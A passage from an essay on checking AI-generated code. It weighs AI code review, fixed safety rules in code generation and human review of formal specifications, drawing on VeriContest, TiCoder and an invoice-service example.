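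He is equally sceptical about handing the job to AI. He argues that the vulnerabilities that matter most usually lie behind long chains of unlikely conditions. An AI checker has a limited budget and can explore only a small part of what a large program might do, so when it finds nothing, it may not have reached the flaw. An attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as it takes, perhaps with a stronger model. Next year's models may also be able to break code that today's models cannot.

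This is a good reason not to treat an AI review as a guarantee, but AI reviews are still useful. In Gnieciak and Szandala's comparison, language models found more flaws than static analysers, and VeriSpecGen raised its score from 81.0% to 86.6% by trying to break its own specifications.

Livshits would instead build fixed rules into the process that generates the code, such as a bounds check on every array access and a step that makes text safe before it goes into a web page. Users wouldn't have to validate anything, because the rules are the same for every program. Such rules could prevent the overflow and the injection in the invoice service, but not the missing authorisation, because the ownership rule is specific to the business.

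The usual reply to Livshits is that reviewing a specification takes much less effort than reviewing code. This is convincing for the ownership rule. The rule fits on one line, and a billing manager can judge it without knowing C. The manager doesn't have to reread it whenever an agent rewrites the service, as long as the rule stays the same.

The reply is weaker when the specification is long. VeriContest's median specification has 26 lines and its median program has 33, so reading the specification instead of the program saves only about a fifth of the lines. Its longest specification has 220 lines. The proofs about Signal depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description. *The Specification Spectrum* calls this problem "specification inversion" and argues that a complete specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the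 program.

Even careful experts miss faults in specifications of this length. Two experts independently reviewed each of VeriContest's preconditions and each postcondition that Post2Exe couldn't convert. The reviews by Xie and colleagues found 27 faults, and in 23 of those cases one of the two experts had at first approved the specification. There were probably other faults that neither expert found. These reviewers knew the notation and were looking for mistakes, so a hurried user who knows neither Verus nor Lean would presumably do much worse.

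A short specification can still leave out too much. The ladder method's postcondition was a single line, `result >= 0`, yet it was labelled "strong". Readers have to ask what a specification omits, and a question about Alice and Bob can prompt them to do so better than a formula can. TiCoder's results suggest that people answer such questions well, but its 15 subjects were professional developers taking part in a study. Livshits offers no experiment to support his prediction about people who program by prompting, but a study of 15 professionals can't refute it.

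Some long specifications can be shortened for the person who has to approve them. *Intent Formalization* points out that one well-chosen rule about a whole module can replace hundreds of rules about its separate functions. For example, the company could require that no part of the service sends a caller an invoice owned by someone else. The billing manager would approve that one sentence, and agents could work out what each function must do to satisfy it. An expert would still have to check how the specification defines "owner" and "caller".
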